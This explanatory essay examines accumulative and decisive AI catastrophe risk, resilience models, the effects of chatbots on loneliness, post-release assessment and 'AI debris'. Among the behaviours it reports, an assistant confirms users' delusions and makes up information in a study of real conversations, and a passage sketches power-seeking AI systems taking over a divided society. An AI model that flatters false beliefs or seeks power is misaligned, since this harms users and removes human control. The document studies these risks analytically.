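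Older forms of the idea include Bostrom's 2002 category of *whimpers*, existential risks in which an advanced civilisation survives but gradually and irrevocably evolves until almost nothing that people value remains. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that researchers had concentrated on dramatic hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure, so they could miss ways a fragile society might collapse without an extraordinary shock.

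### From local disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh uses *systems analysis*, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to divide the path to a catastrophe into four steps. The first is a disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model. The disturbance then spreads through connections, such as other programs that use the faulty model's output. It grows when each program adds errors to those it receives, or when the effects return to where they began. Finally, the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, which she compares to glass shattering under increasing pressure.

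Both of her hypotheses follow these steps. On the decisive view, one superintelligent system causes a disturbance that can reach almost every part of society. Nothing corrects it, because each resource the system gains helps it gain more. On the accumulative view, many AI systems cause separate disturbances, each affecting only some institutions, which then combine and strengthen one another. This view depends on the assumption that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up.

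Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens.

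Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause market crashes and riots, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario is coherent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lost resilience. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that even a modest shock could destroy a sufficiently weakened society. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is a large shock that would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A clearer illustration would apply the same small shock to a resilient society and a weakened one, and show that only the weakened one collapsed.

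### Harms that make one another worse

A *polycrisis* is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI could cause one because it will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, which will interact to do much more damage than the sum of the harms in isolation. Bales also claims that the total damage could be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

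Bales considers a world much like the present one. No single government or company dominates it, it changes slowly enough for people to keep up, and no AI system has unlimited goals like the paperclip machine's. He expects harms in this world to interact mainly by reducing society's ability to deal with other harms. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. Responding to one emergency uses up resources that another will need, as when Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

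Some harms could also feed back on themselves. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society, the disruption increases unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people are more likely to believe disinformation. He points out that such a loop is most worrying if its effect fades slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. Suppose the first round does 10 units of harm, and each later round does a fraction f of the harm of the round before. The total is

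10 / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5 the total is 20, and with f = 0.9 it is 100. If f is 1 or more, the harm grows without limit. To show that a loop is dangerous, an assessor therefore needs to estimate f as well as show that the loop exists. Bales does not estimate f for any of his loops.

He describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI systems that people no longer controlled the result. Or power-seeking AI systems could take over a society too divided to resist, even if they would have failed against a healthy one. The last route means accumulative harms could make a decisive event more likely, so an assessor who estimated the two risks separately could underestimate both.

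Bales leaves out most of AI's benefits because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. For example, AI might help defenders of computer networks more than attackers, and it might make governments more capable. He also recognises, but sets aside, that one harm can reduce another, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. This is a reasonable way to identify a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is, because the same technology that causes the harms may also speed up recovery from them.

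### Institutions that need people less

In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and Bales, important institutions stop working properly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which institutions may work very well but no longer serve people.

The argument begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century.

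If AI systems could do people's work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can ignore much of the population if they keep the elite and the army loyal. Even a dictator needs human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse.

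Attempts to protect people in one area could make them more vulnerable in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be prosperous and lose only their influence. In the more extreme case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live.

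The mechanisms would affect a hospital differently. In Kasirzadeh's account, years of cyberattacks, staff cuts and bad AI advice use up its spare capacity, until an ordinary flu season overwhelms it. In Bales's account, a cyberattack closes wards while false rumours discourage vaccination, and together they kill more patients than they would have separately. In the account of Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems run the hospital smoothly and taxes on AI companies pay for it, but its managers no longer have to care what patients want.

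A test of resilience would not detect the patients' disempowerment, because their hospital could withstand almost any shock. Chin conflates disempowerment with loss of resilience. He defines gradual loss of control in nearly the same words as Kasirzadeh, as a loss of resilience that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But his example comes from gradual disempowerment. AI spreads, takes over people's jobs, and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. This involves no sudden trigger, so an assessor who waited for one would miss the harm.

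One difficulty with the disempowerment argument is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies, and Norway remained democratic after it found oil. But Norway already had strong institutions, and pensioners live in countries where most other people's work still matters. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of society's dependence on people's work is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. This is true, but it also means there is little evidence about what such a society would be like.

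They suggest tracking the change, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures would show whether institutions were coming to need people less, but not when people could no longer reverse the process.

### A small model of resilience

Kasirzadeh's argument is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, which is also its maximum. Each year disruptions remove 4 points and recovery restores 3, so after t years resilience is

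R = 100 − (4 − 3) × t

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by one point a year, and that any shock larger than its remaining resilience destroys it. The society would survive a shock of 60 in year 10, when its resilience is 90, but not in year 50, when its resilience is 50. This is the accumulative hypothesis in its simplest form, because the shock is the same size both times and the earlier losses of resilience determine whether the society survives.

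If recovery restores 4 points a year instead of 3, resilience never falls. The disruptions are equally frequent and harmful in both cases, so an assessor could not tell which case applies even from a complete list of AI incidents. The assessor also needs to know the rate of recovery quite precisely. If the estimates of 4 points lost and 3 points restored each year could each be wrong by half a point, the net yearly loss could be anything from 0 to 2 points, and resilience after fifty years could be anything from 100 to 0.

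Recovery might also speed up or slow down as damage accumulates. People may do more repair when there is more damage. If recovery restores a tenth of the lost resilience each year, resilience falls until it has lost 40 points. Recovery then restores 4 points a year, which offsets the disruptions, so resilience settles at 60. This is the stock equation from the previous section, with damage as the stock.

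Kasirzadeh and Bales expect the opposite, that damage will make recovery harder. Suppose recovery is 4 points a year at full resilience but shrinks in proportion as resilience falls. The society can then stay at 100 indefinitely if nothing else happens to it. But if a single shock lowers its resilience to 95, recovery falls to 3.8, which no longer keeps up with the disruptions. The gap below 100 then grows by 4% a year, and resilience reaches zero in the 77th year. (All these numbers are invented.)

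| Recovery each year | Start | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 points | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Always 4 points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A tenth of the lost ground | 100 | 74 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 points at full resilience, less as resilience falls | 95 | 93 | 64 | 0 |

The first ten years are a poor guide to the rest. The society that settles at 60 loses 26 points in that time, while the one whose recovery is weakening loses only about 2, so someone who had seen only the first decade would probably worry about the wrong society.

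Researchers could measure how quickly particular institutions recover, although no single number can capture real-world resilience because the strength of a power grid and public trust in the courts have no common unit. For example, they could record how long hospitals take to restore services after cyberattacks, how long displaced workers take to regain their former pay, or whether trust in the news returns after a wave of fabricated videos. Slower recovery after each shock would support the accumulative hypothesis, and early-warning signals are also meant to detect this slowing.

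Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales provides measurements of this kind. Kasirzadeh says researchers still have to model the feedback between AI and society and check those models against historical data and experiments. Until they do, the hypothesis describes how a catastrophe could develop but doesn't show that one is developing in any society.

### Whether societies would adapt

People can also notice that something is going wrong and change it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises this objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

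Jedlička's view has some historical support. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, workers in creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because countries will follow different paths. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States and may absorb job losses better.

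His criticism of Kasirzadeh is somewhat too strong. She says the zigzag in her diagram of the accumulative path represents local recoveries, and she does discuss resistance to surveillance. But in her account, that resistance only leads governments to increase surveillance, and the recoveries never reverse the overall decline. She assumes that recovery will be too weak but doesn't show it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI-assisted police could suppress protests before they became effective. Their answer is also an assumption, although Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

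Resistance is also different from recovery. Jedlička thinks AI could divide societies into hostile groups, some dependent on the AI industry and others opposed to it. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause, even before such AI exists. Such a conflict would be another disruption and could further reduce resilience. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect it to end well. Adapting can also mean getting used to a harm, as when Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual temperatures that still bothered them.

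Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without the extinction or permanent collapse of humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most economies were growing again within two years, and the same connections that spread the virus helped to distribute vaccines.

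### Unknown thresholds and unfalsifiable stories

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis relies on critical thresholds, but she doesn't say where any of them are. She acknowledges this in a footnote, where she writes that setting a threshold would require risk assessment, historical precedents, expert consensus and continuous monitoring. She leaves that task to other work.

A government can see that its hospitals have too little spare capacity without knowing a threshold, but it needs one to judge how close society is to collapse or how much to spend on preventing it. In the resilience model, a society whose resilience settles at 60 survives if the largest shock is 50 but collapses if a shock of 70 arrives. Some institutions may have no threshold.

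Another problem is that almost any bad trend can be made to fit the hypothesis. Falling trust in newspapers would count as lost resilience, but rising trust could also be explained as a local recovery within a general decline. Even decades without a collapse would not count against the hypothesis, because the triggering event might not have happened yet.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint about research on existential risk from AI in general. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that researchers cannot prove or disprove such predictions, only judge how plausible they are. They searched for papers in September 2024, before Kasirzadeh's article appeared in its journal. Her attention to economic,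 political and military institutions answers part of their criticism, but not their objection that such predictions cannot be tested.

Researchers could make the hypothesis more testable by predicting specific results. For example, they could predict that hospitals that rely heavily on AI will take longer to recover from each successive computer failure, compared with similar hospitals that use it less. If recovery times stayed the same or got shorter, that would be evidence against harms accumulating in hospitals. A series of such results should make an assessor less confident in the hypothesis for the whole world, though a single one would not refute it.

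Kasirzadeh also recommends computer simulations. These could show which combinations of harms would be most dangerous, but a simulation with invented recovery rates would only reproduce the assumptions built into it. She responds to the criticism that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how AI affects society and shows where to monitor. The world may well be that complex, but a model with more adjustable parts can more easily fit any outcome, so complexity increases the need for measurements.

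### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species that might become superintelligent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. In slides about the paper, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as large language models, from building products with it and from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. He stresses the big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

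If AI spreads slowly, institutions will have more time to recover from each disruption. In the resilience model, the yearly loss might be 2 points instead of 4, and a yearly recovery of 3 points would more than offset it. But slow spread doesn't guarantee safety, because even a small yearly loss accumulates if recovery is smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions are closer to Kasirzadeh's than their title suggests. They recommend addressing catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, and warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that their argument also doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. Several of these harms also build up in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

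*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The resilience model supports this point, since the society whose recovery is weakening changes very little in its first ten years. But we would also expect a normal technology to start slowly, so a slow start doesn't help decide between the two views.

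### Models that count only decisive events

Some estimates of existential risk leave accumulation out altogether. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model by three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They list four ways in which humanity could survive. AI could reach a technical limit, society could ban dangerous AI, powerful AI systems could have goals compatible with human survival, or people could reliably keep such systems safe. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. (The 50% is only an illustration.)

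Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit would not remove accumulative risk, which she calls *aggregative*. AI systems that never became superintelligent could still spread through banks, governments and armies and make them more fragile. The outcomes that the model counts as survival therefore carry some risk of their own. If that risk were 10%, another invented figure, the total chance of catastrophe would be

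0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.10 = 0.156

or about 16%, which is two and a half times as high. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be much smaller than 10%. But a model that leaves it out treats it as zero.

Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would provide enough warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks, but points out that an accumulative risk may cause no such accident until it is too late. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, decades of deregulation had allowed banks to hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves were so low that one shock could spread through all of it.

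Caution may not help much either if decision-makers consider one choice at a time. Under the *precautionary principle*, roughly, they should not choose a policy with a sufficiently high chance of very serious harm. Adding one more AI system to one more government office hardly changes that chance, so the principle would permit it. If they considered all such decisions together, the same principle might require them to stop. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not determine whether to consider the decisions separately or together. Kahn's problem of small decisions can therefore arise even when everyone is trying to be careful.

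Kasirzadeh proposes that a network of bodies watch separate sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Vredenburgh suggests learning from the *stress tests* that became important after the financial crisis, in which central banks estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Nobody has developed an equivalent for the effects of AI on society, but some parts of one would be simple. A hospital could practise working without its AI systems for one day each year to see whether its staff were finding it harder.

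## Assessing systems that stay in use for years

A yearly exercise of that kind would measure how much staff depend on a system, which no test before release can do because the dependence develops only through use. A *persistent deployed system* is a technical system that keeps operating or having effects long after its release. Its assessor has to keep measuring while people use it, and sometimes after they stop.

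### What a test before release leaves out

If a developer tests an AI assistant in 10,000 conversations and finds no serious harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is below about 3 in 10,000 conversations. If people then hold 100 million conversations with the assistant every day, a rate below that limit could still mean up to 30,000 seriously harmful ones daily.

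Even this limit holds only if real conversations resemble the test, and they may resemble it less over the years. An assistant that began as a tool for programmers may acquire users who are lonely or ill. A hospital system may receive data on a disease that emerged after developers trained the system. A model that could only write text can do more damage once somebody connects it to a bank account. People also adapt to these systems, as when fraudsters learn which claims a detection system lets through.

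Dependence can raise the risk without any of these changes. Suppose a system that recommends drug doses is wrong in 1% of cases, and pharmacists catch nine out of ten of its mistakes. One patient in 1,000 then gets a wrong dose. If the pharmacists come to trust the system and catch only half of its mistakes, five patients in 1,000 get a wrong dose. The system is as accurate as on its first day, so repeating the original test would not reveal the increase in risk.

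### Who can still change or stop a system

An assessor who finds a problem after release needs somebody who can act on it, and who that is depends on how people run the system.

In a *hosted service*, the developer runs the model on its own servers and people use it over the internet. The developer can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once. This makes faults easier to correct, but a safety test can go out of date as soon as the model changes.

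Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it, including by removing its safeguards, but can switch off only that copy. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. If the developer withdraws the model, existing copies remain, much as a persistent chemical remains in the environment after a ban, and people can still make more. Nobody has a full record of how people use the copies, so assessors have to rely on surveys, reported incidents and tests of publicly shared versions.

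An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as searching for information and sending messages, and it may run for days unattended. The person who started it can usually stop it. The company that owns the computers it runs on can shut them down, and if the agent relies on a hosted model, the model's developer can cut off its access. But somebody has to know the agent is running. If an employee set one up to reorder supplies and then left the company, it might keep placing orders. Each order might look normal even if the whole series did not. In 2026, developers began to monitor sequences of an agent's actions as well as single actions.

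An institution can also build software into its own work, as when a tax office uses a program to choose whom to investigate. The office has the authority to stop using the program, but doing so may be difficult if staff have forgotten the old procedure. Often only the supplier can change the software.

One system can combine several of these arrangements. If the tax office's program sends each case to a hosted model, the model's developer could alter the office's decisions without anyone there noticing. An assessor should therefore ask who can change each component and who can stop it.

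### Trials of chatbot use

Much of the research on how AI systems affect people over weeks or months concerns chatbots and loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal.

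People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group that did not use a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, was responsible. The first version of the paper also described differences between the randomly assigned groups, but a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

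A French trial did include a control group, who carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked the other participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). Compared with the control group, these participants became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those who talked to AI rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. A developer who monitored only how much people enjoyed their conversations would have missed the harm.

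The French trial is stronger evidence of harm than the correlation with heavy use, because people were assigned to groups at random and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. But the participants were asked to have such conversations, and people who seek them out may react differently. A trial of this size also has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations, so a clearly detected effect could still be small.

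Smaller, shorter studies have had more favourable results. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell in the control group. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with first-year students. Chatting with a bot left them in a better mood than writing a journal entry did, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

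*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial with 183 people. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), after 21 days, people who chatted daily with an AI companion were no lonelier overall than people who played word games. This doesn't contradict the French result, because a trial with 183 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more, eight times the smallest difference the French trial could detect.

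Researchers can test whether effects build up with repetition by varying the number of sessions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared 2,028 people who had 21 chatbot sessions over four weeks with 1,506 who had one session and then waited a month. The effects depended on both repeated exposure and how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship.

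A month is still short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. This better measure therefore supports only the first half of a possible feedback loop in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. Developers also replace models often, so a year-long study may measure the combined effect of several versions, some no longer available.

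### A week of real conversations

Researchers can also study what people say to AI systems outside experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The company has data that outsiders can't normally obtain, but it has an interest in the results.

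Sharma and colleagues looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that go against their own values. (Gradual disempowerment concerns whole institutions that come to need people less.) In the most common severe form, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information. For example, it told some users that their relatives or government agents really were conspiring against them. This form occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

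In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, people appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that the assistant wrote and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following an assistant's advice don't return to the conversation and say so.

However, rates this small are sensitive to mistakes by the AI models that rated the conversations. If the models wrongly gave a severe rating to just 0.05% of conversations, about two thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale. That is good general agreement, but it doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.05%.

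About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so the overall rate could rise without any change in the model if people began to use it less for code and more for personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The study's data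 are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Conversations with disempowerment potential also received a thumbs up more often than average, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of safety.

The study's design leaves out some slow harms. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. They argue that repeated distortions can compound over a person's life, but they did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they cannot tell from their data whether the same people were affected repeatedly.

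### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and each person has 1,000 conversations over a few years. If the harm strikes independently, with the same chance in every conversation, the formula for accumulated probability gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

so it reaches 63% of people at least once. Now suppose that the harm falls entirely on a vulnerable 1% of people. To produce the same average, it must occur in 10% of their conversations. Nearly all of them experience it, and nobody else does, so it reaches only about 1% of people.

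| Conversations per person | People reached if harm strikes independently | People reached if harm falls only on the vulnerable 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

Among a million people, there would be a million harmful conversations in both cases. If harm occurred independently, about 632,000 people would have at least one harmful conversation, with an average of 1.6 each. If it were concentrated, 10,000 people would have about 100 each. The average rate is 0.1% in both cases, so an assessor could not use it to tell them apart. After only ten conversations per person, the number of people affected would also be similar.

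An assessor could examine two conversations from each person to tell whether harmful conversations occur independently or are concentrated among certain people. In a sample of a million people, about one would have two harmful conversations if they occurred independently, compared with about 100 if they were concentrated. The developer would have to link conversations by the same user, which creates a privacy risk, but it could use codes instead of names and publish only the totals. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, calls for independent long-term research and transparent monitoring after release, and linked conversations would be useful for both.

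Real harms probably fall between the two extremes. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users seemed vulnerable or dependent on the assistant. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites evidence that emotional conversations are concentrated among more engaged users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a link between AI companionship and worse outcomes for people with few social contacts. These findings suggest that harm is somewhat concentrated, but they don't show how much.

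Trials that report only averages can easily miss harm concentrated in a few people. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, a vulnerable 1% would have been about ten people, or roughly one in each of the nine groups. Even in the French trial, if 1% of the people who talked to AI had become lonelier by a full standard deviation, the group's average would have changed by only 0.01 standard deviations, a fifth of the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect. Larger trials would help, but recruiting more of the people whom researchers expect to be vulnerable would be more efficient.

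The distinction also affects what a developer should do. If harm occurs independently, the developer has to change how the assistant behaves with everyone. If it is concentrated in a few people, the developer may do more good by recognising them and directing them to human help.

### One assessment from release to withdrawal

Software embedded in an institution is easier to follow through its whole life, because the institution keeps records of the people it affects. Suppose a city housing office buys software that predicts which tenants will fall behind with their rent, so that staff can offer them help early. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

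Before release, the office tests the software on the records of 2,000 tenants who fell behind in the past. It flags 1,800 of them and misses the other 10%. The office also measures how many such tenants its staff can identify without the software. It will need that baseline later and can't collect it once everyone relies on the software.

Once the office starts using the software, the help it gives flagged tenants affects how many of them fall behind. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 flagged tenants would fall behind without help, and help prevents half of those cases. Only 300 then fall behind, so the software seems to have been right about 300 tenants when it was right about 600. To get a fairer measure, the office hides the scores of a randomly chosen tenth of tenants from staff, who handle those cases using their own judgement.

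In the third year, 200 tenants in this hidden group fall behind, and the software had flagged only 150 of them. It now misses 25%, a larger change than chance would plausibly produce. Perhaps a local factory has closed and people who had always paid on time have lost their jobs. Some of these tenants would have received help if staff had seen their scores, but hiding the scores also keeps staff in practice at judging cases without them.

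The supplier offers to retrain the software on recent records, but these include tenants who paid on time only because the office helped them. If the supplier ignores this, the new version will rate such tenants as safe and may stop flagging the people who benefit most from help. The supplier could avoid the problem by training on the hidden group alone, though it would have much less data. The office should then test the retrained software as if it were a new system, and compare it with both the previous version and the staff's original performance.

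In the seventh year, the city decides to end the contract. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sets out a protocol for retiring a system, a stage that Frimpong thinks most AI governance neglects. Under the protocol, the organisation should decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw a system. It should then keep records of the system's outputs and the decisions that people based on them, because without those records a tenant who had wrongly missed out on help could not prove it. It should also review past failures and give people a way to challenge old decisions after the system has gone.

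### AI debris

Frimpong uses the term *AI debris* for the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that still influence decisions after people stop using it. He divides this debris into six types and gives a question for identifying each. The table applies his questions to the housing office.

| Type of debris | What an assessor would ask after the software is gone |
|---|---|
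| Capability | Can staff still identify tenants in difficulty without the software? |
| Data | Do tenants' files still contain its risk scores? |
| Procedural | Do the office's forms and routines still assume that a score exists? |
| Equity | Are particular tenants still in debt or homeless because of its mistakes? |
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the office in general, even if the software never affected them? |
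| Accountability | Can the office name the person responsible for putting things right? |

These types can occur separately. The office could retrain its staff but still have old scores in its files, which could affect a tenant's next application. New software trained on those files could learn the old software's mistakes.

Frimpong's evidence is two cases that others had already investigated. The first is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from ten years of the company's hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men, and it marked down applications that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool. Recruiters had seen its recommendations, so it may have influenced how they judged applicants afterwards, but no independent account shows that it did. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence is an inference.

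The second case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefits. It treated dual nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Many went into debt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had been compensated, two years after the algorithm's last use.

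The Dutch case shows that switching off a system does not repair the harm it has done. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Frimpong's argument, because officials accused most of these families while the algorithm was still running. To show that debris caused new harm, an investigator would need to find, for example, that officials kept treating dual nationality as suspicious after 2019 because of the algorithm's old scores. The figures also cover the whole scandal, and the algorithm was only one of its causes. Officials interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could force parents to repay a full year's benefit, and that policy could have ruined families without any software.

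Two cases also can't show how common AI debris is, particularly since Frimpong chose systems that had become notorious. A better test would ask his six questions of a group of organisations a year after they had withdrawn similar systems, including some where nothing had gone wrong. Also studying organisations that had withdrawn ordinary software would make the results more informative, because old habits and bad records can outlast any system.

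Organisations have little reason to volunteer for such a study. Frimpong points out that his protocol asks them to document their failures and name a responsible officer, which would give regulators and victims evidence to use against them. He expects them to follow it only if regulators or large customers require it, and if the law gives some protection to those who report failures honestly, as it does in aviation.

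## Assigning responsibility and setting limits

An organisation that retires its own software can name an officer to repair the damage. Responsibility is harder to assign when thousands of parties have each added a little to the same harm, because each can say the harm would have been as bad without its share. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether this is a good excuse, and the answer affects how a regulator should limit such harms.

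### Contributions too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit tested the excuse with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) describes two versions. In the first, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives a different victim a thousand electric shocks at once. Each shock is too weak to feel alone, but together they are agony. In the second, each button gives one of these shocks to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called the second group the Harmless Torturers, and thought they acted just as wrongly as the first.

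He offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to feel, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to great suffering. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

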